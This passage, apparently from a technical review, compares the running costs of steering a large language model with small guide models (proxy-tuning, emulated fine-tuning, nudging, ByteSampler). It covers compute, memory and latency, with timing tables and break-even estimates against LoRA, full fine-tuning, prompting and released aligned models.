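| 70B | Two 7B models | 20 |
| 13B | Two 7B models | 108 |
| 32B | Two 1.5B models | 9 |

Steering adds relatively little compute only when the large model is much larger than the small ones. With a 13B model and a pair of 7B models, the small models together use more compute than the large one.

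Nudging takes more computation than the small model's share of the words, about a tenth, would suggest. The small model also has to read everything the large model writes, and each time it is asked for a word, it drafts up to 16 tokens to check whether the reply should end. For a 100-token reply with ten one-token nudges, a 7B model would read 90 tokens and draft up to 160, which is up to 25 percent of a 70B model's computation. By this count, nudging saves no computation compared with a logit difference that uses two 7B models. A shorter draft would reduce the computation.

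### Memory

All the models have to stay in memory during generation. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 70B model needs 140 GB and each 7B model adds 14 GB. Two 80 GB GPUs can barely hold the 70B model and one 7B model. A second 7B model brings the total to 168 GB, which requires a third GPU or lower precision.

Each model also keeps its own cache of intermediate results for the text it has already read, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for every token. The caches grow with the length of the text and the number of users served at once. ByteSampler regularly deletes branches that turn out to be wrong, which would otherwise fill its cache.

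Mitchell and colleagues needed both the base and chat versions of Falcon-180B for their down-scaling test, but the two did not fit in the memory of eight A100 GPUs at 16-bit precision. They had to reduce the precision to 8 bits, which may have affected the quality of the text. Up-scaling needs only one of the 180B models.

### Waiting for three models

Besides adding computation, the method can slow generation. It must combine the models' scores for each token before any model can start on the next, so running the models one after another on the same hardware delays every token. Liu and colleagues timed this for proxy-tuning with two 7B models. They used artificial prompts made of the word "hi", forced each reply to a fixed length, and compared the times with those of directly aligned models.

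| Prompt and reply length (tokens) | 13B aligned (seconds) | 13B steered (seconds) | 70B aligned (seconds) | 70B steered (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.35 | 41.55 | 55.73 | 88.17 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.40 |

Steering took about 2.4 times as long as running the large model alone at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B, while parameter counts would suggest 2.1 and 1.2. For the long replies, the two small models added about 25 seconds to the 13B model's time, or roughly 12.6 seconds each. A 7B model therefore took about three quarters as long as a 13B model, though it has only about half the parameters. Small models don't run as fast as their size suggests, so parameter counts underestimate the delay.

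Running the models at the same time on separate GPUs removes most of the delay, but the developer has to pay for the extra GPUs. In a pilot version, proxy-tuning on three GPUs took about as long as a directly aligned model on one.

### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding is another way to reduce the delay: a small model drafts a block of tokens, and the large model checks the whole block in a single pass. This saves time because the large model takes almost as long to produce one token as to check several.

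Mitchell and colleagues adapted speculative decoding to emulated fine-tuning. The small aligned model drafts a block of tokens, and the two base models each score the whole block in one pass. Combining the scores shows which token the full method would have chosen at each position. The method keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from this choice, replaces that one, and starts a new block. The speed-up doesn't change the final text.

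| | Tokens per second on ELI5 questions |
|---|---|
| Steered 70B, no drafting | 6.1 |
| Steered 70B, blocks of 2 | 9.5 |
| Steered 70B, blocks of 4 | 13.2 |
| Steered 70B, blocks of 8 | 15.1 |
| Steered 70B, blocks of 16 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary 70B model | 9.3 |
| Small 7B aligned model | 28.0 |

Having the small aligned model draft blocks of eight tokens made steering nearly 2.5 times as fast, because its drafts usually match what the combined models would generate. Blocks of 16 were slower than blocks of eight because an early wrong token wastes more work in a longer block, even though longer blocks save more passes when the whole draft is right.

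The steered model ran about 60 percent faster than an ordinary 70B model. This speedup isn't an advantage of steering, because a directly aligned 70B model could use the same small model to draft its replies and would need only one model to check each block instead of two. The small aligned model alone was almost twice as fast as the best steered version, which matters for tasks where steering adds only a few points to the small model's score.

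### Why nudging looked 18.6 times as fast

Fei and colleagues timed nudging, averaging and proxy-tuning on 100 arithmetic problems with Gemma-2 models. Nudging took 286 seconds, averaging took 3,026 and proxy-tuning took 5,330. Proxy-tuning therefore took 18.6 times as long as nudging, but this ratio is weak evidence of how much time proxy-tuning inherently needs.

In this test, the program sent a separate request to a model server whenever it needed a prediction, and the server kept no cache between requests, so each request made a model reread the prompt and the whole reply so far. Proxy-tuning needs one request to each of three models for every token, or 300 requests for a 100-token reply. Averaging needs 200. Nudging requests up to 16 tokens at a time, and Fei and colleagues estimate that it needs about one request to each of its two models for every 10 tokens, or 20 for the same reply.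 Based on the number of requests alone, nudging should be 15 times as fast as proxy-tuning and 10 times as fast as averaging. The measured ratios were 18.6 and 10.6.

Nudging won even though this version wasted a lot of computation. If the large model generates 16 tokens but its confidence drops at the fifth, the program discards the rest. On open-ended instructions, the program discarded between 48 and 76 percent of the large model's tokens, depending on the model family.

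With caches for both models, nudging Llama-2-70b with a 7B model ran at 0.87 times the speed of the 70B model alone, which means about 15 percent more time per reply. This is the more useful figure for the cost of nudging. Here it is alongside the other measurements:

| Method | Speed compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|
| Nudging, 70B with one 7B model, cached | 0.87 |
| Proxy-tuning, 70B with two 7B models, run in turn | 0.61 to 0.70 |
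| Emulated fine-tuning, 70B with two 7B models, no drafting | 0.66 |
| Emulated fine-tuning, 70B with two 7B models, blocks of 8 | 1.62 |
| Proxy-tuning, 13B with two 7B models, run in turn | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| ByteSampler, one 8B model writing byte by byte | 0.21 |

The hardware and software differed, so small differences between rows mean little. But Mitchell and colleagues' result without drafting falls within the range that Liu and colleagues measured for the same method, which makes both measurements more believable. Based on these figures, nudging is about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as proxy-tuning at this size.

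ByteSampler is the slowest because the model runs once for every byte instead of once for every token, and an English token is four or five bytes long. On its own, Llama-3.1-8B took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes with ByteSampler and 2.85 seconds without it. Judging by parameter count, the two 1B OLMo models would add another quarter to the ByteSampler time, so steering Llama with them would take roughly six times as long as running Llama normally. A small model from the same family would be much faster to use.

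### When does direct training pay for itself?

Steering adds a little compute to every reply, whereas training the large model directly uses extra compute only once. If training takes T GPU-hours and steering adds a fraction f to the compute needed to run the large model, direct training uses less compute overall once the large model itself has run for more than T/f GPU-hours.

The 11,776 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning that Fei and colleagues cite were used to train Tulu 3 405B on H100 GPUs. With nudging's 15 percent overhead, the break-even point is about 78,500 GPU-hours of ordinary generation (11,776/0.15), where the extra compute from nudging equals the compute used for that training.

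The time to break even depends on how much people use the model. A company that runs it on 1,000 GPUs would break even in just over three days. A laboratory with 16 GPUs running day and night would need almost seven months, or almost seven years if it used the model for two hours a day.

The break-even point is sensitive to the overhead. The 15 percent figure comes from a 70B model with a 7B guide. If a 7B guide added only 2 percent to the GPU time of a 405B model, in line with its share of the parameters, break-even would move to about 590,000 GPU-hours. At 50 percent, as in the slower proxy-tuning tests, it would fall to about 23,600. The calculation also leaves out the earlier stages of alignment, the cost of collecting data and any failed training runs, all of which would favor steering if included. But it assumes that the steered model is as good as the directly aligned one, which it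 often isn't.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another alternative to steering, besides full training. It keeps the large model's original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional weights in each layer, which takes much less memory than updating every weight. After training, a developer can merge the additional weights into the original ones, so the model runs as fast as before.

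Liu and colleagues also tried LoRA on the trivia and arithmetic tasks for which they had trained 7B guides.

| | TriviaQA (%) | GSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, proxy-tuning | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B, LoRA | 66.0 | 32.4 |
| 13B, full fine-tuning | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B, proxy-tuning | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B, LoRA | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, full fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.9 |

LoRA did better in three of the four comparisons, including both at 70B. It even beat full fine-tuning on trivia. The researchers suggest that LoRA handles small changes best, and trivia answers are short and already similar to what the base model writes. Learning the unusual format of the arithmetic solutions is a bigger change.

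Proxy-tuning took much less training time than tuning the large model directly. On four A100 GPUs, fully fine-tuning the 7B guide for arithmetic took 2 hours 35 minutes, while training the 70B model with LoRA took 39 hours 20 minutes. For trivia, the times were about 30 and 459 hours. Liu and colleagues conclude that proxy-tuning is valuable even to someone who has the large model's weights, especially when training efficiency matters.

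But regular use soon cancels this saving. For arithmetic, proxy-tuning saves about 147 GPU-hours of training. If it makes the 70B model take 1.5 times as long to run, LoRA uses less GPU time overall after 294 GPU-hours of use. That is about two and a half days on the five GPUs that Liu and colleagues used to run the 70B models. For trivia, it is about four weeks. The LoRA model also scores 9 points higher on arithmetic and almost 13 points higher on trivia.

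This comparison covers training for a single task, so it doesn't show how LoRA compares with steering for general alignment, where proxy-tuning could use a ready-made small chat model and need no training. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Fei and colleagues tested LoRA, so there is little direct evidence of how steering compares with the most practical alternative for models with public weights.

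### A prompt or a released model

A prompt with example answers needs no second model and no training. A server can process Lin and colleagues' fixed prompt once and store the result, which then mainly takes up memory and leaves less room for the conversation. Without this cache, the large model has to read all 1,011 tokens of the prompt again for each new question. Fei and colleagues compared the prompt with nudging on answer quality but not on running time. With caching, the prompt would probably need less computation than nudging.

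If the large model's developer has already released an aligned version, using it usually takes the fewest resources. It needs no extra training or memory, and it runs at full speed. Such versions existed for most of the large base models in the main experiments, and Mitchell, Liu, Fei and their colleagues all used them as the standard to aim for.

Steering therefore makes the most economic sense when no suitable aligned version exists. A developer might want to try a new base model before paying to align it, or might need an unusual style or safety policy that only a small model has learned. A research laboratory can also test many small aligned models on one large base model without training the large one each time. In all these cases the large model generates relatively little text, so the total overhead stays below the cost of training it.
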